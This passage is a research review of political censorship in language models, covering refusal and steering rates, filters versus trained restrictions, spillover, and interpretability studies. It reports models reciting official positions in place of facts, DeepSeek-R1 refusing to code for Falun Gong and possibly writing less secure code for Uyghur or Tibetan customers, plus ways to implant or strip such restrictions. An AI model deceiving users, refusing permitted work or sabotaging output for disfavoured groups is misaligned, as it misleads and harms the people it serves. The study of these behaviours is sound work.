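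Eight of the 46 models returned too many errors to use. Of the other 38, only four had a difference above 20 points: Ernie and Qwen3-8B, both at +74, Amazon's Nova at +38, and a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan at +21. Another four, including DeepSeek V3.1 and a model from Tencent, were between 10 and 20. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were all within 10 points of zero, but so were Kimi K2 and another DeepSeek model.

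The result for Amazon's Nova has no obvious explanation, though Frank suggests that its training data may have contained Chinese government positions. A model's country of origin is a poor predictor of its result on this test.

### What is in the weights and what the service adds

The clearest evidence that DeepSeek built restrictions into a model's weights comes from R1, which it released in January 2025. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied the published version, which anyone can run without DeepSeek's service.

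R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on sensitive questions it often skipped this step and gave a stock reply. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it wrote that Taiwan had always been an inalienable part of China and predicted reunification under the Communist Party.

Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored and three other models classified as harmless. They drew the topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and most of the questions from Reddit and Twitter. R1 gave a stock statement in favour of China in 97.3% of these cases and openly refused in only 2.7%. R1 was therefore already censoring mainly by steering a year before the Qwen3.5 models appeared. This may also help explain why DeepSeek's model had the most inaccurate answers in Pan and Xu's study, since a stock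 statement doesn't count as a refusal but usually leaves out the facts.

To measure how often R1 censors, the researchers wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, because the collection included only questions that R1 had censored. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics. The lowest rate was 67%, for questions on the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to the famine of 1959 to 1961.

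The restriction applied to answering questions, but apparently not to summarizing or translating text on the same subjects. Naseh and colleagues translated 1,965 of the deleted articles into English and asked R1 to summarize them or translate them into another language, which it did without any sign of censorship. They also translated the 10,030 questions, and R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. A service filter that looked for forbidden subjects should have blocked the summaries too. Training on example questions would instead produce a restriction that weakens as the task or language becomes less like the examples.

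Such training needs few examples. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning exercises and mixed in 30 of R1's stock replies about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. It also began to censor other Chinese topics that the added examples didn't cover. With only ten examples, training the model to refuse openly worked better than training it to give stock statements (98.5% against 82%), probably because every refusal used the same sentence.

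Other DeepSeek models can behave quite differently. DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13% of the 10,030 questions. Six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output each censored at most 0.3%. Frank tested one of those six, and human coders found propaganda in 78% of its Chinese answers. The difference is most likely due to language, since Naseh and colleagues questioned the small models in English. The model refused no questions in Frank's English test, so someone who tested it only in English could easily conclude that it had no political restrictions.

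Alibaba's QwQ-32B was much stricter on Alibaba's own website than when run from its published weights, though Naseh and colleagues give no figure for the website. Run from the weights, it clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, and most of those 13 were about Tiananmen. Naseh and colleagues also don't report how many of QwQ's answers were steered, so the published weights may be less open than 13 refusals suggest.

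In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan through OpenRouter, in English and in the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. For several questions, including whether Taiwan is a country and when its National Day is, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned only an HTTP 400 error, the code for a rejected request. A model only produces text, so something outside the weights must have stopped the request. Qwen3 Max answered other questions, calling Taiwan a province of China. The product evidently combined a filter with a model that gives China's official position. Ko tested it only through the API, so the test can't show how much of that position comes from the weights.

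| Model | Passed in Chinese, of 10 | Passed in English, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Grok 3 | 5 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2 | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 |

These scores measure agreement with Taiwan's position more than accuracy. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, did most of the scoring alone. An answer passed only if it acknowledged the island's sovereignty and self-government, so a model that neutrally described both sides' claims could fail. This may be why a French model did worse than the Chinese model MiniMax.

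Ko also argues that DeepSeek Chat's lower score in English points to deliberate propaganda for foreigners, but the evidence is thin. The model passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and none the other way round. Ko's approximate test gives a p-value of 0.046, but the approximation is unreliable for such small numbers. An exact test gives 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

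### Taking the politics out of the question

Some sensitive questions are also hostile or inflammatory, and a model might refuse them for that reason. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate these refusals from refusals over the topic itself. They built 3,600 politically charged requests, half from tweets that had been censored in five countries and half by adapting a list of prompts sensitive in China to six countries. They then used GPT-4o to reduce each request to its topics and asked the models only whether they could answer questions about those topics.

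The idea is that a model that refuses in order to prevent harm should be more likely to answer once the accusation is removed, whereas a model that avoids the subject itself should still refuse.

| Model | Refused the original | Refused the stripped version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B version) | 25.8% | 11.8% |
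| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |

By this measure, Alibaba's model avoided political subjects slightly less than OpenAI's did. DeepSeek's model had the highest refusal rate after the stripping, apart from Llama 3.1 8B, whose figure means little because 87% of its replies were irrelevant or nonsensical. But the "DeepSeek R1" in this test is one of the smaller models built on Meta's Llama and trained on R1's output, not the model that Naseh and colleagues found heavily censored.

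The test is better at detecting general caution than Chinese censorship. Only about a twelfth of the requests were the China versions of the rewritten prompts, so a model could refuse all of those and still have a low overall refusal rate. When Yadav and colleagues compared countries, the models as a group refused requests about China and Russia most often and those about the United States and France least, but a model that complied with requests about one country tended to comply with requests about the others. A model can also answer "yes" when asked whether it will discuss Taiwan, then recite the official position once a user asks about it. Yadav and colleagues deliberately left such answers out of the study. A follow-up question about the subject would have made the test much more informative about Chinese models.

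### Russian and Western models refuse too

Models from outside China also sometimes refuse to discuss political figures. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia, all dating from 2024, to describe 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats and soldiers. They asked each model in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supported. The models refused 3.3% of the requests overall, and two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often.

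The Russian models were most reluctant to answer when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen also refused more often about people born in China than about others. Google's Gemini, with its standard safety filters on, refused more than any other Western model, and most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Companies in all three countries seem to be most careful about politicians from their own countries, though probably for different reasons. An American company may worry about a false statement during an election, while a Chinese one has a legal list of risks to avoid.

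The form of a refusal gives some indication of whether it came from a filter or from the model itself. DeepSeek and Gemini sometimes returned an error instead of an answer, and the Russian services often sent the same prepared message in reply to different questions. Both patterns suggest a filter. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of the former American president, YandexGPT replied that the internet has many sites with information on the subject and linked to Yandex's search engine. Refusals that varied in wording more likely came from the model, and some of those may have been honest admissions that it had no information about the person.

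Baidu's Wenxiaoyan refused few questions about Chinese figures but often left out information. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model failed to mention praise or an accusation that at least 80% of the models had included. For accusations of serious crimes, only nine of the 57 people born in China met that threshold, so that result rests on very few cases. Most of the models used for the comparison were Western, and Wenxiaoyan also wrote shorter answers than most, which leaves less room for praise or blame of any kind.

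## Chinese models on subjects the rules do not name

When CEIAS asked DeepSeek V3.2 about human rights in Estonia, which China's rules for chatbots don't mention, the model shifted to the Chinese government's position on human rights. This is spillover, where a trained restriction affects subjects it was not written for. It complicates the breadth test, because a model that behaves oddly on unlisted subjects may have different values or only an imprecise restriction.

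### Forty questions about 37 places

In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, first in English and then in machine-translated Mandarin. The countries covered every continent and included both close partners and rivals of China. Some questions were about cuisine, geography or schools, and others were about elections, press freedom, ethnic minorities or surveillance. The rest were about each country's position on matters such as the war in Ukraine or the South China Sea, on which Beijing's position is well known.

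Claude then scored how far each answer had strayed from the country in question:

- 0: any mention of China is relevant to the question
- 1: the answer contains needless references to China
- 2: material about China displaces much of the material about the country
- 3: the answer barely deals with the country and reads like official Chinese rhetoric

CEIAS counted scores of 2 and 3 as failures. In English, 551 of the 5,760 answers failed, just under 10%, and about two thirds of those were complete diversions. This total excludes questions about Taiwan itself, which CEIAS analysed separately.

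| Model | Failures on the ten most sensitive topics, English | The same, Mandarin | Failures on other countries' Taiwan policy, English | Failures on all questions about Taiwan itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 75% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 81% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% | 86% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | 8% | 62% | 42% | 50% |

All four models gave clean answers about food, geography, history, education and most economic subjects. Failures were concentrated in questions about rights, dissent and international order. When asked in English how a country treats its political opposition, Kimi failed 69% of the time and DeepSeek 19%, while Qwen and GLM hardly ever did. The average failure rate for the four models on this question was 23% in English and 65% in Mandarin.

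CEIAS asked Kimi how Australia views the current international order. In a typical answer, Kimi wrote a sentence about Australia's devotion to peace, then moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and the "community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi Jinping's slogans. Kimi answered this way whether the country was friendly or hostile to China, and whether it was a democracy or a dictatorship.

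Taiwan was the exception, because mentioning it was enough to set off the official answer. Qwen's answer to a question about Taiwan's national cuisine began with the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. The rules forbid undermining national unity, and a question about Taiwan's "national" cuisine treats it as a nation, so this isn't really spillover.

Qwen's restriction seems to be strict but narrow. Its 14% comes largely from the question about Taiwan policy. Its average on the other nine sensitive topics is about 6% in English, whereas DeepSeek's is still about 30%. Frank gave two smaller Qwen3.5 models the maximum score for steering on Chinese subjects, so a low rate of spillover doesn't mean a model is unrestricted on the subjects the rules do cover.

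CEIAS acknowledges several weaknesses in its test. It reached the models through OpenRouter, where the hosting companies may add their own instructions or run altered versions. The results therefore show what an OpenRouter customer would get, which may differ from how the models themselves behave. CEIAS asked each model each question once per language, at a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical, so the test gives little evidence of how the models would respond to other wordings. Claude scored the answers, and no blinded human panel checked its scores.

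The experiment also included no Western model. That hardly matters for the worst English answers, since nobody expects ChatGPT to repeat Xi's slogans when asked about Australia. It matters more for the Mandarin answers, because much Chinese writing about human rights is official prose, and any model that learned from it might use the same phrases. Asking an American model the Mandarin questions would have shown how much of the jump from 24% to 59% on the top ten topics comes from the language alone.

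### A restriction aimed too widely

Suppose a company trains its model on a few thousand questions about press freedom, dissidents and minorities, each with an approved answer. The questions are all about China because that is what the regulator cares about. Since the country never varies, the model doesn't learn that it matters, and the simplest pattern to learn is that any question about press freedom gets this kind of answer. Someone who then asks about press freedom in Kenya gets an answer that was meant for questions about China and still mentions China.

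The approval test does little to discourage this, because a lecture on China's achievements doesn't count as a refusal.

A model with a general outlook, such as a preference for public order over dissent, would make different mistakes. Asked about Estonian police breaking up a march, it would stay on the subject of Estonia and defend the police for reasons to do with that country. It would probably also side with a headteacher against protesting pupils, even in a dispute with no political vocabulary. It should show the same preference in any language, whereas GLM failed on 8% of the sensitive questions in English and 62% in Mandarin.

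So the failures look like the result of a filter that triggers on too many subjects. The models could also differ in outlook, but the CEIAS scale couldn't detect that. For example, an answer that defended the Estonian police without mentioning China would have scored 0.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, used a method that could pick up more kinds of difference. They put the same questions to eight models and versions of models, most of them Western, and measured how far each stood from the rest. In one version, a language model scores every answer for evasiveness, refusal and slanted framing. The deviation on question *i* is

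*d*ᵢ = target's score − median score of the other models

and the model's overall deviation is the median of all the *d*ᵢ. The other version turns the answers into vectors and measures the average distance between them, so it should also notice a model that answers frankly but takes an unusual position.

R1 on DeepSeek's own website differed greatly from the other models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, but not on 100 questions about sensitive American subjects. Arbabi and Kerschbaum argue that a difference in general training or ability would have appeared in both sets, so the gap points to something DeepSeek did about China in particular. The same reasoning counts against a difference in values as the explanation.

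A third set of 50 questions was about Meta, the owner of Facebook. R1 unexpectedly stood out on the questions about censorship by Meta, which have nothing to do with China. But censorship is one of the topics on which CEIAS found failures, and this time the answers came from DeepSeek's own service instead of OpenRouter.

The version of R1 that Amazon hosts showed no unusual deviation even on the Chinese questions. This is hard to reconcile with Naseh and colleagues' finding that the published weights are heavily restricted. The questions in this audit, which GPT-4o wrote, may have been milder, but nobody has tested that explanation.

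### Insecure code for Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports spillover in computer programs. The American security company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and added an irrelevant detail about the customer to the system prompt, such as that it was a financial institution based in Taiwan or an organization run by Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. CrowdStrike tested the published weights directly so that any filters in DeepSeek's app or API would not affect the results. A language model rated the programs from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person checked 85 of the ratings and found the rating model 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

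With no added detail, 19% of R1's programs had serious flaws. When the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is about eight percentage points. CrowdStrike ran each task five times, so the comparison is between about 48 flawed programs out of 250 and 68 out of 250.

A gap of that size would turn up by chance roughly 3% of the time, if the programs can be treated as independent. CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of details, so three or four such gaps should have appeared even if none of the details mattered. But chance gaps would have been scattered across the list, which also included car makers, drug companies and retailers. Chance is less likely to produce the pattern the firm reports, with significant effects for Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

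R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. This result is more striking than the security flaws in its code, and it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what counts as secure.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage anyone. It suggests the cause may be "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. Political training may have led R1 to associate the name Uyghurs with bad things, and that association may then worsen whatever R1 writes next, including a login page. The firm says it doesn't have enough information to know.

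A simpler possibility is that R1 writes worse programs for any customer portrayed as a villain in its training text. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, an earlier account of the same research in Tom's Hardware, reports that code for the Islamic State contained nearly twice as many flaws as usual, and Western text is also full of hostility to the Islamic State. Other companies' models might do the same, but CrowdStrike's account gives no flaw rates for Western models with the same details added.

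An attempt to repeat the finding failed. A researcher on LessWrong, gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four approaches:

- 20 tasks, five times each, rated from 1 to 5 as in the original
- the same tasks with a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw
- ordinary programming problems, to see whether R1 became less capable
- 282 tasks from a standard security test, checked by a program that analyses code instead of by a language model

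None showed a noticeable difference between two of CrowdStrike's trigger phrases and a control. On one set of problems, R1 kept working even for a company whose stated aim was to promote Falun Gong. It began to refuse only when the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

This is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike than it looks. The first approach used only about 100 programs for each phrase, too few to detect a rise from 19% to 27% reliably. The baseline was also much higher, with 85% of R1's programs counted as vulnerable when the prompt didn't mention Falun Gong, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. The post says that its writers had no background in security and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design. One commenter read the programs and thought the 85% was accurate. The test with 282 tasks is the best of the four because it doesn't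 rely on a language model's opinion.

For now, the effect on code should count as unconfirmed. Even if it is real, it wouldn't show that R1's values differ in general. The restriction would have spread from answering questions to writing programs, but much the same names would trigger it. A request that mentioned a customer in Lisbon instead would get the same code as before.

### Moral questionnaires

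CEIAS and CrowdStrike both looked for traces of Chinese politics in places where they don't belong. A more direct way to find a different outlook is to ask the models about subjects that no regulator cares about, such as divorce or loyalty to friends.

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. The first was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about matters such as care, equality, loyalty and purity. The second was a set of 19 items from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as euthanasia or divorce can be justified. Each model answered with a number, 20 times, in English and in Chinese. The researchers compared the models' average answers with those of more than a thousand people for the first survey and more than five thousand for the second, about half of them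 Chinese and half American.

Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers adjusted each person's and each model's ratings to average zero. They then calculated the cosine similarity between a model's ratings and a person's, which after this adjustment equals the ordinary correlation.

All 20 models resembled the Americans more than the Chinese. On the World Values Survey, similarity to Americans exceeded similarity to Chinese people by about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones. On the moral questionnaire, the researchers found no difference between the two groups of models. The models answered slightly more like Chinese people when asked in Chinese or told they were Chinese. On the World Values Survey, matching the language raised the similarity by 0.042, while matching the maker's country raised it by only 0.008.

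The details are also evidence against a hidden Chinese outlook. The models and the Americans rated statements about care for others far higher than the Chinese participants did. They were also more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese participants were, and less accepting of corporal punishment. On average, the Chinese models were slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones.

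This is a forced-choice quiz with the usual weaknesses, and it left out the survey's questions about political systems, which have no Chinese answers to compare with. Five models refused to answer some of the World Values items, so the main comparison on that survey excludes them. The moral questionnaire also doesn't distinguish the two nations very well, since the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. But the models' answers leaned towards the Americans much more heavily than that.

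The best recent evidence on the other side comes from *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026). It scored two Chinese and two American models on Hofstede's dimensions, which compare national cultures on traits such as indulgence. In their "native" languages, the Chinese models taken together closely reflected Chinese values, and the American models closely reflected American values.

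Two things weaken this result. DeepSeek didn't fit the Chinese profile and was the most indulgent of all the models, so the match depends heavily on the other Chinese model. The maker and the language also changed together, so a Chinese model answering in Chinese may fit the profile because of the language, and an American model answering in Chinese might have fit it too. Haslett and colleagues found that language mattered about five times as much as the maker on the World Values Survey.

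Haslett and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Liu and others (2024), in which ChatGLM-2 and Ernie expressed collectivist values while GPT-3.5 and Gemini expressed individualist ones. This split by country is cleaner than any in the newer work. But the only human comparison group was 30 Chinese university students, whom Liu and others treated as a stand-in for Westerners, and all four models are long out of date. Chinese models may have been more distinctive in 2023 than they are now.

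### Dilemmas

Dilemmas should reveal more than ratings, because they make a model choose one value over another. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short scenes that violated different moral principles and asked which scene in each pair was worse. They read the probability of each choice directly from the model, without letting it reason first.

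Averaged over all the choices, DeepSeek's ranking was almost the same as those of GPT-5.2 and Gemini. All three put physical harm first and disloyalty last, and DeepSeek differed only by swapping liberty and sanctity in second and third place. Authority was near the bottom of all three lists, so the averages showed no distinctively Chinese regard for it.

Wasson and colleagues warn against reading much into this agreement. They tested whether a model's choices fit any ranking, so that a model that finds A worse than B and B worse than C also finds A worse than C. They divided the scenes by severity and presented each group with the two scenes in both orders, which made 12 sets. DeepSeek's choices loosely fitted a single ranking in nine sets, but it never followed the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. GPT-5.2 did so in half of its sets. Across the five models, reversing the order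 of the two scenes changed the ranking, or the way the choices broke it, in 26 of 30 cases. The averaged ranking matched none of DeepSeek's individual ones.

DeepSeek and its American rivals look alike here partly because averaging hides what each model did. The study doesn't support the idea of a distinct Chinese hierarchy of values, and offers little support for a shared Western one. Most of these models hardly have a hierarchy to compare, judging by the consistency test.

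In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) had six models rate dilemmas about matters such as bribery and tax evasion in nine languages. He expected more lenient answers in the languages of countries with weaker institutions. When the scenarios were vague about the state of the institutions, an exploratory analysis found this pattern in every language except Mandarin. Answers in Mandarin were almost the same as answers in Danish, although the two languages came from places whose institutions differed as much as any in the sample.

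Powdthavee suggests that most answers in Mandarin reflect a Western moral baseline and that content moderation in Chinese models distorts some of the rest. Both explanations would fit the findings on questionnaires and spillover. But his analysis pools Chinese and Western models, so it is better evidence about the effect of Mandarin than about the effect of who made the model.

Role-play gave similar results. In Khetan and Khetan's staged conflicts, DeepSeek and Qwen scored as far left as the Western models. The eight models clearly disagreed on only one of the ten traits, moral certainty, and their scores for deference to authority averaged only 6.1 out of 20. DeepSeek also gave left-leaning answers to the Washington Post's questions about American politics.

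### Advice in a crisis

Researchers have most openly claimed that Chinese models share a distinct character on foreign policy. *Hawkish AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-V3 shared a "troubling tendency" towards escalation with "other Chinese LLMs like Qwen2". The claim is based on 400 scenarios written by experts, in which a model advises a government on a military crisis, an intervention, cooperation or an alliance.

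The full results don't support the emphasis on China. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models, four of which recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The four were the Chinese models DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the smallest of Meta's Llama models. If nationality made no difference, both Chinese models would still be among the four about one time in five. CSIS found nothing distinctive about DeepSeek on intervention, cooperation and alliances.

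In the benchmark, all the models gave more aggressive advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China. Chinese regulation can't be the reason for this bias, because the American models showed it too.

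## What happens inside a model that censors

The tests described so far judge models by their answers, but when a model's weights are public, researchers can also record and alter the calculations behind those answers. Frank did this with the kind of small models whose Chinese answers he had checked for propaganda, and he describes their censorship in three stages. The model detects that a question is sensitive, routes it to a policy (refuse, recite the official position or answer normally), and then produces the text. If he is right, the restriction is in the second stage, and someone could in principle remove it without erasing what the model has learned about the subject.

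### Hidden states, probes and directions

A language model turns each word of a question into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a few dozen layers. Every layer adjusts each list, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier words. The list for one word at one layer is called a hidden state, and in Qwen3-8B it has 4,096 numbers. The hidden state for the last word carries information about the whole question.

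A linear probe is a small separate program that tries to read one thing from a hidden state, such as whether the question is politically sensitive. It multiplies each number *h* by a weight *w* and adds up the results, along with a constant *b*:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₉₆*h*₄₀₉₆ + *b*

A score above zero means "sensitive". The researcher trains the probe on questions with known labels, and the model itself does not change.

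A direction is a pattern of change across all 4,096 numbers in a hidden state. To find a political direction, Frank averaged the hidden states from sensitive questions and subtracted the average for harmless questions. The result is roughly how the hidden state changes when a question becomes political. A researcher can then weaken or strengthen this pattern while the model answers and see whether the answer changes.

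The intervention is necessary because a probe finds only a correlation. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) gives an example from a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion weights. In almost every refusal, the model had ended its written reasoning as soon as it began. But when the researchers forced it to do this, it refused only 3 of 100 questions, so skipping the reasoning was rarely enough to cause a refusal.

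### Detecting a sensitive question

Frank wrote 24 sensitive questions on six subjects, including Tiananmen, Tibet and Covid, and matched each with a similar question unrelated to Chinese politics. In all nine of his main models, a probe separated the two groups perfectly at every layer he examined.

This is weak evidence that the models have a special representation of forbidden subjects, because probes in Qwen3-8B were just as good at telling questions about food from questions about technology, or science from history. They also reached 100% accuracy at nearly every layer after Frank shuffled the labels, so that "sensitive" and "harmless" no longer meant anything.

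Training the probe means choosing 4,096 weights to satisfy 48 conditions, one for each question. With so many more weights than conditions, a solution almost always exists, whatever the labels are. We therefore can't learn anything about censorship from a perfect score on the training questions.

In a better test, Frank trained the probe on five subjects and had it classify questions on a sixth, which it could do only if sensitive questions on different subjects had something in common inside the model. Accuracy at the best layer was between 93.8% and 100% in the eight models he lists. When he shuffled the labels in a similar test, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing.

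These figures are somewhat generous. Some held-out subjects had only two test questions, and Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. At layers he fixed in advance, accuracy was 78.8% for Zhipu's GLM-4 and 83.3% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, both still well above chance.

Detection is a poor guide to how a model will answer. Microsoft's Phi, which isn't subject to Chinese rules, reached 99% at its best layer. Qwen2.5-7B also reached 99% and answered almost every Chinese question with propaganda, while GLM-4 reached 94.8% and answered most of them accurately. A model needs some representation of Chinese politics to discuss the subject, so it isn't surprising that all of them have one.

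Frank's favourite example is Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Probes detected sensitive questions in Yi too, but the model refused none of them in English and only about 6% in Chinese. He concludes that Yi has the first stage without the second. However, he left Yi out of his main results because of data problems, and he reports only its refusals. By his own argument, a model that never refuses may still recite propaganda. GLM-4 is a better example, because human coders read its Chinese answers and found no propaganda.

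### Suppressing the political direction

To test whether the political direction affects answers, Frank suppressed it in four models: Qwen3-8B, GLM-4, Phi and a DeepSeek model with seven billion weights. He reports that refusals stopped in all four and that three then answered accurately. Suppressing unrelated directions, such as those for sentiment and formality, had small and inconsistent effects.

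But the three models that answered accurately had rarely refused before the intervention. Out of 48 questions each, GLM-4 had refused five, Phi three and DeepSeek's model two. Human coders classified a sample of 32 answers from before the intervention and 32 from after it.

| Type of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong, garbled or off the subject | 5 | 4 |

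(One of the earlier answers fits none of these categories.) The models answered mostly accurately after the intervention, but they gave only two more accurate answers than before, which could easily be chance. The questions also seem to have been in English, and these models censor much less in English than in Chinese. DeepSeek's model gave mostly propaganda when asked in Chinese, so repeating the experiment in Chinese would be a much better test of whether accurate answers can be recovered.

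Qwen3-8B had more to suppress, since it refused 23.6% of a larger set of 72 questions. After the intervention it stopped refusing but began to describe the wrong events. It substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen, and Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation to criticize the party in the 1950s. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 14% lost the subject entirely and 19% were incoherent. Only 1% were accurate. (Frank gives the share with a wrong event or date as 72%, which apparently includes the answers that lost the subject.)

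Frank concludes that policy and knowledge are entangled in this model. The signal that marks Tiananmen as forbidden overlaps with the information that it was a 1989 student protest in Beijing, and suppressing one also removes the other.

The intervention may have been too blunt, though. The average difference between questions about Tiananmen and questions about other topics includes everything distinctive about Tiananmen, not only that it is forbidden. Frank also collected the 96 answers at a range of intervention strengths, and the strongest interventions damaged the model's ability to write.

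The effect also depended heavily on how many subjects Frank used to derive the direction. Suppressing a direction derived only from questions about Tiananmen ended refusals on Tiananmen, but suppressing one derived from eight subjects together reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals only from 23.6% to about 18%. The smaller drop is hard to reconcile with his broader statement that refusals disappeared, and it suggests that the model handles at least some forbidden subjects separately.

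### Politics and safety

Chinese models, like Western ones, also refuse to help with violence or fraud, so their political censorship could be the same mechanism applied to a few more subjects. To test this, Frank derived a second direction from harmful and harmless requests and calculated its cosine similarity with the political direction. A value of 0 means the two directions are at right angles.

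The similarity between the two directions was close to 0 in Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek's model, Phi and Yi. In GLM-4 it reached 0.93 in the early layers, but fell to 0.16 when Frank defined the political direction with a broader set of questions. These estimates depend heavily on the questions used. Yi's similarity was 0.83 when measured with only eight pairs of safety questions, but 0.06 with 120 pairs.

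Two directions at right angles can still affect the same later calculation. Frank suggests that this happens in Qwen3-8B, because he found that suppressing its safety direction also removed political censorship. But in his own classification, 35% of the answers were still refusals and another 23% were evasive, which doesn't fit his suggestion well. The safer conclusion is that these models mostly represent politics and danger separately, so political censorship isn't merely a side effect of general caution.

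### A trigger and its amplifiers

The first study used "routing" only as a name for whatever connects detection to the answer. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) looked for the components that make this connection in Qwen3-8B, Phi and Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. It concentrated on attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them.

Frank gave the model a sensitive question and a matching harmless one, and swapped the activity of a single head between the two runs. If a head helps start a refusal, putting its activity from the harmless run into the sensitive run should make an ordinary answer more likely, and the opposite swap should make one less likely. Frank tested ten heads on 120 pairs of questions, and one stood out on the two tests taken together. This head responded mainly to the sensitive word in sensitive questions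 and mainly to punctuation in harmless ones.

The first head's effects were small, at 1.1% and 0.3% of the difference that Frank was trying to explain. But when he switched it off, five of the six later heads he examined contributed less to a refusal. He calls the first head a gate and the later ones amplifiers. Phi and Gemma had a similar arrangement in other places, with three of five later heads affected in Phi and two of three in Gemma.

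The gate triggers the response but does not control all of it. Frank tested this in Phi on refusals of harmful requests, with human judges. The model refused 33 of 33 requests normally and 32 without the gate. Refusals fell to 8 only when he intervened on ten heads spread across several layers. Nobody has shown the same for political refusals in Qwen3-8B, but the small effects of its gate suggest a similarly distributed process.

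The follow-up repeats the first study's claim that detection doesn't determine the answer, largely on the same evidence, but is more cautious about everything else. It draws firm conclusions only about whether a model refuses, and treats finer distinctions, such as between evasion and accuracy, as exploratory. The gate and amplifiers may explain how Qwen3-8B comes to refuse, but they don't explain how a model comes to recite the official position. This is a large gap, because the newer Qwen models censor mostly by steering.

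Qwen3-8B refused nine of 120 questions in 15 political categories, and eight of those nine were about Tiananmen.

### The facts behind the false answers

When a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist, Pan and Xu could not tell whether it lacked the facts or had learned to avoid them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, March 2026) found good evidence that two Qwen3 models had learned many of the facts they usually denied.

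Researchers prepared 90 questions on 12 subjects, such as Falun Gong and the treatment of the Uyghurs. For comparison, they compiled more than 1,500 facts from the answers of an uncensored OpenAI model and had another company's model check them. They then asked each Qwen model every question ten times. When asked about the Uyghurs, for example, a model usually claimed that the government protects their culture, but occasionally it described the restrictions on them.

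Over ten attempts, the smaller of the two models revealed 26% of the facts. After further training on general examples of honesty, it revealed 73%. None of those examples covered the censored subjects, so the training can't have supplied the missing facts. Even training on ordinary conversations made the answers more truthful, which suggests the restriction is easy to weaken by accident. No method eliminated all the false answers.

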